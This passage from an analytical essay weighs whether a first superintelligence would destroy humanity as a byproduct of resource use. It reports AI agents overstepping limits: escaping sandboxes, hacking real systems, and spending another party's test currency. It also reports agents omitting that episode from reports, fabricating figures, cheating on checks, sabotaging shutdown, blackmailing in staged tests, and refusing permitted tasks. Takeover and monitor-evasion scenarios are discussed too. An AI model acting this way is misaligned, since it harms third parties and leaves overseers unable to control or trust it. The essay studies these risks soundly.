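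Suppose training has a 95 percent chance of making an AI willing to be switched off and otherwise leaves it with a random goal. If the AI has 99 ways of staying on and one of being switched off, a random goal gives it a 99 percent chance of preferring to stay on. Its overall chance of preferring to stay on is then 0.05 × 0.99, or just under 5 percent. The two figures differ because of the probability that the goal is random, which the theorems do not supply.

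Thorstad is less convincing about what training would probably achieve. He expects that even a superintelligence whose moral learning and training data were far from perfect could reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. But an AI could reach that conclusion without being motivated to act on it. Thorstad's own reluctance to rob old ladies comes from human nature and a human upbringing, and an AI would have neither.

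### From random goals to trained ones

Random goals are also a poor model of the strict indifference that premise 2 requires. If the utility of every outcome is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that human survival makes exactly no difference to the agent is zero. About half of such agents would get higher average utility from outcomes in which humans survive, and the other half from outcomes in which they do not. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do model a strictly indifferent AI, but they assume its indifference from the start.

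The proofs therefore support conditional claims about maximizers. A maximizer that is indifferent to the human region but can use what is there will take something from it if it gains more than it loses by doing so. A maximizer with an unknown goal will tend to prefer positions that let it do more, and will find near-absolute power very attractive if it would lose little by getting it. Neither claim establishes how likely training is to produce a maximizer, or one with the necessary kind of goal. Training might even give an AI an aversion to seeking power. Tarsney argues that such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power if we know nothing about an agent's goals, but developers who train for it would have grounds to expect it.

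Tarsney writes that a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He does not claim that his theorems establish that figure, because he does not argue that real AI systems' goals will be anything like random. Gallow recommends careful empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, and whether they will have any at all.

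## What present AI systems show

Gallow advised studying what desires AI systems actually have, and for now researchers can study only present systems. They can't use these systems to test premise 1, because none could reshape the material world unopposed. But the systems' behavior can show whether training tends to produce systems that neglect people (premise 2), that seek more than their users gave them (premise 3), and that keep seeking more after they have enough (premise 4).

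The clearest evidence would be a system that acquired resources without being asked, for a goal of its own, and left other people worse off. An example would be an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) that tidied a company's customer database as instructed, then rented a thousand servers on the company's account for a project nobody had assigned.

Other behavior can easily look similar. An agent that broke into a colleague's server to finish the database sooner would be persisting with its assigned task, and would presumably have no use for the server afterwards. An agent that altered the test that checks whether the database is tidy would be cheating on its score, which takes fewer resources than tidying the database. Researchers might also write a scenario in which an agent about to be shut down finds the keys to the server room. If it used them, it might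 only be continuing the story in the most obvious way.

### Taking what the task requires

In an early example from 2024, OpenAI gave its model o1 a "capture the flag" exercise, which involves breaking into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target computer failed to start. ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment* describes how o1 gained access to the system running the exercise, started a new copy of the target and had it print the text. OpenAI wrote that the model "gathered more resources" when its goal proved impossible, and connected this with instrumental convergence. The company considered the breach benign because its security did not depend on the barrier o1 had crossed.

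In a case from June 26, 2026, OpenAI told an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading program and install part of it on a test network, where every transaction has a fee, but nobody gave the model any currency for the fee. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the model searched 362 addresses, found one with enough currency and spent somebody else's balance. The currency has no value outside testing. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* adds that the model considered whether this was ethical and decided it was because the tokens were worthless. The model left the episode out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it three months later.

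This is a small version of Omohundro's chess robot, which robs a bank because money helps it win. The model went after currency only because the task required some, which supports premise 3. But it looked for enough to pay the fee, paid it and reported the job as done, so the case does not support premise 4. The model's excuse also fits poorly with strict indifference, since an AI that gave other people's interests no weight would not have needed one unless it expected somebody to read its reasoning.

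The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. To register an account it needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to buy a number. That failed, but it found another way to register. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

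Nobody had asked for a phone number, an email address or cryptocurrency. Each was useful only as a means to the next step, so this is the kind of instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described, sustained over a long task. The final goal was to find the hidden text, as Anthropic had told the model to do, and Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents of goals beyond the assigned task.

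It is harder to establish how little the model cared about the people it harmed. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem, that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later reran the model from points in the middle of the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. This did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as a combination of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

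Biased reasoning can make a system that cares about people behave like one that doesn't. Suppose a model gives ten times as much weight to avoiding real harm as to finishing its exercise. It will go ahead whenever it puts the chance that its target is real below one in ten, so it can harm real people if it rationalizes its way to a low enough estimate. Premise 2 would be false of this model, but the people it harmed would be no better off than if the premise were true. It is unclear whether more intelligence would correct such a bias or just make the rationalizations more convincing.

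Two other Claude models behaved somewhat better. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it realized the mistake. Its decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued in Anthropic's reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

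Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Only 9.2 million of them showed signs of internet access that called for a closer look, which makes the result less reassuring. A simulated version of the exercise is a better guide to how often models do such things when they can. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

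In a similar incident in July 2026, several OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards gained internet access and entered other organizations' systems, including those of the AI repository Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's summary of its investigation. The news site Transformer called it a textbook case of losing control of an AI, but said the models did it because it was a good way to achieve the goal OpenAI had set.

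Some agents have also started hacking during clerical work, which is a much larger departure from their instructions than attacking the wrong target during a hacking exercise. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that the research group Transluce traced several intrusions to agents that were trying to answer ordinary research questions. When normal methods failed, some agents began looking for weaknesses in websites. One agent, apparently from OpenAI, tried unsuccessfully to hack a US Department of Education site. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that used other people's access keys without permission while looking for company earnings figures, then made up the figures when it still couldn't get them.

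In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The company rated two of them critical and had taken months to discover them. When it published six of the earlier cases, OpenAI warned that individual reports do not show how often its models misbehave. All these cases are therefore better evidence of what agents sometimes do than of their usual behavior.

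In one published case, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints and to be "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The notes sound as though the model had a goal of its own, but it may have been imitating the many similar instructions that people have written to make chatbots misbehave. The notes don't include anything it wanted to do with its freedom.

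### Agents in each other's way

Experiments with several agents come closer to a contest over resources. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model were each told to translate one program into a different programming language. They did not know about each other at first, and only one could succeed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Some agents locked their rivals out of the system.

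Outcomes varied widely between models. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to decide which version of the program was fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. In other runs with Mythos models, the agents reached a truce only after one had locked out the rest and then let them back in.

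These agents attacked each other because each was an obstacle to the others, which is the second of the three reasons an AI might kill people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an AI would fight for control than that it would destroy bystanders. The truces are also hard to apply to an unopposed superintelligence, because copies of one model are evenly matched and each has something to fear from the others. Some agents gave up an advantage they had already won, which is more encouraging.

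Another of Anthropic's experiments is a better model of harm as a byproduct. Agents had to submit their jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, as often as 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. No agent was hostile to the others. Each used the system as much as seemed useful for its own job, and together they made it nearly unusable. But an agent that foresaw this would have sent fewer requests out of self-interest, so poor planning contributed as much as indifference did.

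SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports a similar case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a website for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

### Staged tests and cheating

The most alarming results come from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behavior. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that researchers typically give a model a goal and sensitive information, then add conflicting instructions or a threat of shutdown. Models in such scenarios have lied, sabotaged tasks and blackmailed people. In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

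Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) traces the blackmail by Claude models to pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. That fits the idea of role-play, since the text presumably includes many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. Blackmail learned from fiction is weak evidence that a model values its own survival. Such blackmail could still do real damage, and Mythos 5 showed that a model's belief that it is only taking part in a simulation provides little protection.

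Models can also recognize tests, which makes good behavior harder to interpret. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI's alignment researchers found that some models reasoned about their situation so elaborately that it was hard to tell whether they thought they were being tested. Bad behavior is also harder to interpret, because a model might have wrongly guessed that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions.

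Cheating is easier to measure. The security company Gray Swan gave agents 25 scenarios in which they could pass a check without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Rates were higher on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest rate, and 78 percent for Grok. The rates clearly depend on the scenarios, but the differences between models are too large to be an accident of the test design.

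Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that cheats 0.8 percent of the time would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred independent opportunities.

Cheating bears on premise 2 because it shows that training can give a system an aim its developers didn't want. It doesn't directly support premise 4. A model that copies an answer key has found an easier way to succeed. A superintelligence that wanted only a high score might be satisfied with very little, unless it also wanted to protect that score forever. In that case, it would resemble the AI that never stops checking its million paperclips.

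### Signs of restraint

Present models often refuse to use harmful means. Some agents in Anthropic's translation experiment stopped competing rather than escalate. According to ITmedia's report on Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, Mythos 5 sometimes refused tasks that the rules permitted but it judged unethical, or tried to negotiate how much of the work it would do. An AI that did not care about people would do this only to appear to care. Anthropic considers this behavior only partly good, because a model that follows its own judgment is harder to predict.

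Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also checked whether any of the training tasks could encourage power-seeking, either by rewarding the pursuit of goals far beyond the task or by making resources and influence useful for a high score. An early version of the model rated each task out of 100 for this risk, and no task was rated above 18. Anthropic's staff reviewed every task rated above 5 and found nothing worrying. This is some evidence against premise 4 for that model, but Anthropic admits that it has no precise definition of what it was looking for, and that rewarding long-term planning could in theory lead to power-seeking even if every rewarded outcome was harmless.

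Another reason for doubt is that AI failures may not reflect the pursuit of any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. A model whose errors are mostly bias behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, while errors that are mostly variance are more like industrial accidents. In a simplified environment, errors became mostly variance as models grew larger. If the same were true of a superintelligence, it might cause terrible accidents, but it would be unlikely to strip a planet of its resources, because that takes the consistent, long-term effort that the byproduct argument assumes.

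However, the measure can count a rare disaster almost entirely as variance. Suppose a model does the right thing in 99 of 100 attempts and makes a catastrophic choice in the other one. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the squared bias is 0.01² = 0.0001, so 99 percent of the error counts as variance. The catastrophic attempt does the same harm however its error is classified. In the Claude incidents, the model's behavior was also largely consistent within each attempt, since every run included between 10 and 34 hours of active work on the same goal.

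### Why the risk is still low

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents as one reason (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk is low.

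Part of the reassurance comes from limits on what the models can do. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that even if the model copied itself to outside computers and kept running there, it would have little potential to cause major or irreversible harm. The company also doubted that the model could act coherently and in secret for months. Anthropic's checks have been less dependable. The company acknowledges in its assessment of the four incidents that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. Its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior, but another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's statements about a simulation misled it.

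Safety that depends on a model's limits cannot carry over to a superintelligence, which by definition lacks those limits, but good motivation could. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found no misaligned goals that appeared consistently across settings, but it could not confidently rule out misaligned actions in rare circumstances with unusual prompts.

### Extending the evidence to a superintelligence

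People who extrapolate from these cases can point out that nobody designed the behavior. Developers trained models to finish difficult tasks, and some of the models began taking things they had not been given. Omohundro predicted similar behavior in 2008, years before any system was capable of it, and his theory deserves some credit for that. When OpenAI described an internal model that it had taken offline until it could build better safeguards, Mowshowitz remarked that none of the failures was exactly unexpected.

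Greater ability also makes the same faults more dangerous. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, but also its riskiest because it was so much more capable than earlier ones. The company expects a much more capable model with similar tendencies to be riskier still. An agent's carelessness with a stranger's test currency does almost no harm, but the same carelessness might kill everyone on a continent if the agent were able to dismantle it.

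Researchers disagree about whether the faults themselves are getting worse. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told Fortune (2026) that recent leading models show "far higher rates of misalignment than previous models". Anthropic's replication found lower rates in Mythos 5's immediate successors than in Mythos 5, and biased reasoning has generally declined across the company's released models. More alignment training reduced it further. Comparisons on the same test seem to be the better guide to a model's tendencies, but Bengio could still be right about total misbehavior, because newer agents work for longer and with more freedom.

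The main argument against extrapolating from these cases is that the goals came from people and ended with the task. A more powerful version of the same agents might use appalling means to do what its users asked and then stop. This is a serious gap in the evidence for premise 4, but it is smaller than it seems because people also assign tasks with no natural end, such as "increase the company's profits" or "prevent all cyberattacks." An agent that pursued either task as doggedly as Mythos 5 pursued its hidden text could seek more computers every year, even without a goal of its own.

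To destroy humanity as a byproduct, a superintelligence would also have to give people too little weight, or none, and the evidence from present models mostly favors those who doubt this would happen. Models make excuses for harming people, but they stop when the harm becomes undeniable and sometimes refuse to begin. This seems to show concern for people, though it is unreliable and easily rationalized away. Strictly indifferent models would do none of this unless they were pretending to care.

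Anthropic also considers the possibility that a model with consistent bad goals could behave well for months after its release to avoid being caught. The company thinks this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because they are poor at keeping secrets and some of them would have visibly failed to hide such goals. This reasoning offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, which could keep a secret for as long as it needed to.

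## Why being first matters

Even if an AI could keep a secret for as long as it needed to, someone might be able to stop it once the secret was out. Premise 1 assumes that nobody could, which is why the argument is about the first superintelligence rather than superintelligences in general. By the time a second one exists, the first may control the computers, factories and weapons that could have threatened it. But the second may be able to resist the first if it arrives soon enough, and so may people if they have other AI systems that are nearly as capable.

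A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for complete world domination, and an agent can be ahead without having one. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it probably had too few to rule the world, and it did not try. Bostrom calls a world order a "singleton" if one agent makes the decisions at the highest level and has no effective rival. That agent could be an AI, a dictator or an elected world government. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could make itself a singleton, and Tarsney's result about near-absolute power suggests that most agents would want to. Whether any AI gets that far ahead depends on how quickly the leader pulls away from everyone else.

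### AI that improves AI

The usual explanation of how one AI could get far ahead of the others is the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965, which AI companies now call recursive self-improvement. It would begin once an AI was as good as people at AI research, and people would soon be too slow to contribute much.

The speed of this process depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months, and an AI with twice the ability does research twice as fast.

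| Work needed for each doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Just under 2 years |
| Twice as much as for the last one | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| Four times as much as for the last one | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

AI improves AI in all three rows, but only the first row shows an explosion. In the third, returns diminish strongly, because each discovery makes the next one so much harder that progress slows even for a much better researcher.

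The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, meaning that every improvement leads to another of the same size, the present loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. In a simple model, an improvement worth 10 points would lead to a second worth 1 or 2 points and a third worth 0.1 to 0.4, and the total would never exceed 12.5. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He thinks a runaway loop would probably take a major conceptual breakthrough. That offers limited reassurance, because companies want automated researchers to look for such breakthroughs.

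Bottlenecks could slow the loop even if ideas came easily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has identified two, computing power and work that AI does badly. The second takes up a growing share of researchers' time as AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a project takes ten months, and AI does eight months' worth of the work a hundred times faster. The project still takes a little over two months. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take two months, which is five times as fast as before.

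Premise 1 also requires power over the physical world, where some steps are slower still. A chip factory takes years to build, and an AI that designs a new machine has to get somebody to make it. In his 2006 scenario, Yudkowsky avoids these delays by supposing that the AI has molecular nanotechnology. If an AI could not develop such technology quickly, its takeover would probably be slower, giving others more time to catch up or fight back.

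### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the inventor of the mouse

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a possibility nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that sets of tools sometimes go through a burst of mutual improvement, but that these bursts usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world's rate of economic growth.

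The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Engelbart had seen the importance of computers years before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team working on the right plan, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argues that good tools require a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A society therefore outperforms even its most brilliant members, and Hanson saw no reason why a single AI, or a small team of them, should succeed where Engelbart failed.

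Yudkowsky's answer relied mainly on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. An AI that designs a better AI has improved the designer, whereas an engineer with a better computer mouse still has the same brain. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and did not see that AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools do.

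Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed much more about what makes a winner's lead large or small. Leads are larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when a valuable resource is easy to seize and defend. They are smaller when competitors can copy each other, use the same standards or need each other's products. Hanson used these factors to explain why one form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results because, he thought, information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky expected less sharing between AI projects with different values than between Engelbart and his fellow scientists. He also suggested that one AI could take over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and defend it against other AIs, which would also get it around one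 of the bottlenecks.

Hanson's point about communities now looks weaker than his point about leaks. In February 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. A workforce of that size might produce thousands of small insights by itself. Copies of one model could easily overlook the same things, so a hundred thousand of them would probably contribute less than a hundred thousand different people. Still, even if societies do outperform individuals, that offers little protection against an AI that can work as a society of agents.

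### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another and both are improving at the same rate. The following table shows how much better the leader's AI is, and how many engineers' work it could do if the follower's AI could do the work of 1,000.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage | Engineers' work done by the leader's AI |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times | About 1,200 |
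| 5.5 months | 1.5 times | About 1,500 |
| One month | 8 times | 8,000 |
| One week | About 8,000 times | About 8 million |

The lead is three months in every row. A developer with 1,200 engineers would have great trouble dominating one with 1,000, but a developer with 8 million might do it easily. Capability has no natural unit, so the figures only illustrate that the same lead gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster.

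The second row is the closest to how things stand in 2026. METR measures AI models by the length, in human working hours, of the tasks they complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* reports Mozilla's analysis of METR's data. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which only their developers can run, and every 3.9 months for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open models were about 4.4 months behind, so they would catch up in roughly eleven months if both rates continued. Trends like these rarely last that long, though, and Mozilla's technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy for open models.

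Other measurements also show small gaps. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap can be wider for particular skills. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, a skill that would matter a good deal in a takeover.

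The gap between the leading companies is even smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, when Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, found in November that the two companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that on a different index, Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting, but the top models tie at the setting below that.

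If the first superintelligence appeared under these conditions, it would have competitors almost as capable. Within a few months, any company or government with enough hardware might be able to run a similar system. Hobbyists would not have the hardware, since vLLM's developers call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run even the earlier Kimi K3 on vLLM, a program for running AI models. That would be alarming for other reasons, but wide access to similar systems would probably make premise 1 false.

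### Whether the pace is about to change

A narrow lead is reassuring only while progress continues at roughly its present speed. If one developer's AI began doubling in capability every week and its nearest competitor reached the same stage three months later, the leader's AI would by then be about 8,000 times as capable as the competitor's. To keep that advantage below a factor of ten, the competitor would have to be no more than about three weeks behind. The importance of a narrow lead therefore depends heavily on how close AI is to doing AI research by itself.

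Epoch AI tested whether AI can automate AI research by giving two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asking them to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical experiments until one scored well by chance. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in training still could not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a similar failure. Agents wrote papers on two research questions that people had already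 answered in work not yet published. The researchers who did that work rejected both papers, citing poor judgment and a failure to backtrack.

AI is improving very quickly on tasks smaller than the whole research projects in these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of attempts at writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

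Infobae also reports that the researchers on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named. But one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

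An intelligence explosion would require, among other things, AI that does a large share of AI research. This ability is developing quickly, though that progress is not itself an explosion, and bottlenecks and diminishing returns may or may not hold it back. Owen and Bye consider AI far from automating AI research but call its progress "exceptionally fast", and both judgments seem right.

A sudden acceleration might also be hard to see from outside, because it would begin with a model used internally, and comparisons between companies cover only released models. Hyperdimensional predicts that AI research will be automated almost entirely out of public view, without any single recognizable event. Companies also have a reason to hurry. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that whoever automates the research first stands to gain a decisive advantage, which is an incentive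 to take people out of the process. However, OpenAI says that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and it paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face.

Even a huge lead would belong to the company at first. For premise 1 to be true, the AI would also have to escape the control of the people who built it, or persuade them to give it what it wanted.

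### If there are many superintelligences

If several superintelligences reach a similar level at about the same time, none of them can reshape the world unopposed, and premise 1 is false. This argument then fails, but people could still die for other reasons. This assumes that the AIs have different goals. A million copies of an AI that shared the goal of making paperclips would act as one agent, and the argument would still apply to them.

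Deterrence could protect people from AIs that do not care about them. Suppose an AI controls 30 percent of the world's resources, values resources in proportion to their amount, and could seize another 1 percent from people. If the attempt had a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which the AI lost everything, it could expect to end up with 0.9 × 31 = 27.9 percent, less than it already has, so it would leave people alone. If the chance were only 1 percent, it could expect 30.69 percent and would attack. The retaliation could come from a second AI, which might defend people simply to keep the first from growing stronger, much as countries have fought for small neighbors to contain a rival.

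Law might do the same with less fighting. AIs that had to live with one another would each be safer under rules that stopped the others from taking whatever they wanted. If those rules also covered people, breaking the rules to take from people might set a precedent that threatened the AIs' own property. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have particular reason to want rules that protect the weak.

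There is also a chance that at least one of the AIs would value people for their own sake. If ten superintelligences each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 percent. An AI with a tenth of the world's power might well be able to protect a planet. But developers use similar methods and data, so the chances would not be independent. If all ten AIs were certain to turn out alike, the chance would be only 10 percent.

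Deterrence and law both fail to protect people if the AIs can cooperate with one another and leave people out. Suppose three AIs each control 30 percent of the world's resources and people control the remaining 10 percent. If the AIs divide the human share equally, each ends up with about 33 percent. None has gained on the others, so none has a reason to object. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the 18th century, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided up Poland, which ceased to be an independent state for more than a hundred years. Laws can also leave out the weak. For example, human laws protect people from each other very well but do much less to protect chickens from people.

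AIs might find it easier to make such bargains with each other than with people. One AI could let another inspect its code to confirm it would keep a promise, or two could jointly build a successor that pursued both their goals. People can't offer anything like that, and they might have little to bargain with. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in Anthropic's translation experiment, which is slight evidence that AIs can settle their differences. Hanson and Yudkowsky's list of factors includes binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture, which leave the competitors less unequal afterwards but do nothing for anyone outside the agreement.

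The opposite danger is that the AIs cannot cooperate at all. They might fight a war that killed people who had no part in it. Or they might compete so hard that any AI that held back would risk its survival. Suppose that building around human cities and farmland, instead of through them, would delay an AI's expansion by a week. If its competitors double in strength every year, the delay leaves it about 1 percent weaker relative to them. If they double every week, the delay halves its relative strength, and it may not survive.

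In that kind of race, several AIs that each cared a little about people could destroy the human habitat, even though any one of them would have spared it if alone. More competitors would then make things worse. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to leave the Earth alone and punishing any that broke the agreement. People would therefore be better off with AIs that were good at cooperating, provided that some of them cared enough to ask for those terms.

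## How using matter and energy on a large scale would kill people

An AI that used the Earth's resources would kill people only if it took or spoiled something they could not live without. Premise 5 is that it would do so. Simple arithmetic shows that human bodies are worth almost nothing as raw material, although Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms makes that value sound like the source of the danger. It also shows that people would be much more likely to die from losing their land, their sunlight or a tolerable climate. Rounded textbook values for quantities such as the Earth's mass are accurate enough here, because most of the answers differ by factors of thousands or more.

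### Bodies as raw material

*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mass of humanity at about 430 million tonnes, based on 8 billion people with an average weight of 54 kilograms. That is roughly one part in 14 trillion of the Earth's mass, which is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> kilograms. A cube of ordinary rock 540 meters on each side weighs about as much as everyone alive.

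An AI might want a particular element instead. A person contains about four grams of iron, so 8 billion people contain about 32,000 tonnes, enough for 32 billion paperclips. The world's steelworks make about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, or 32,000 tonnes about every nine minutes.

Human bodies are also a poor source of fuel. The fat and protein in a 66-kilogram man contain about 144,000 kilocalories, according to *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*. That is 600 megajoules, or 9.1 megajoules per kilogram, which gives about 3.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules for all of humanity. Satellites measure the sunlight arriving at the Earth at 1,361 watts per square meter. The Earth intercepts a disc of that light 6,371 kilometers in radius, so it receives about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. At that rate, it takes about 23 seconds to receive as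 much energy from the Sun as the chemical energy in every living person.

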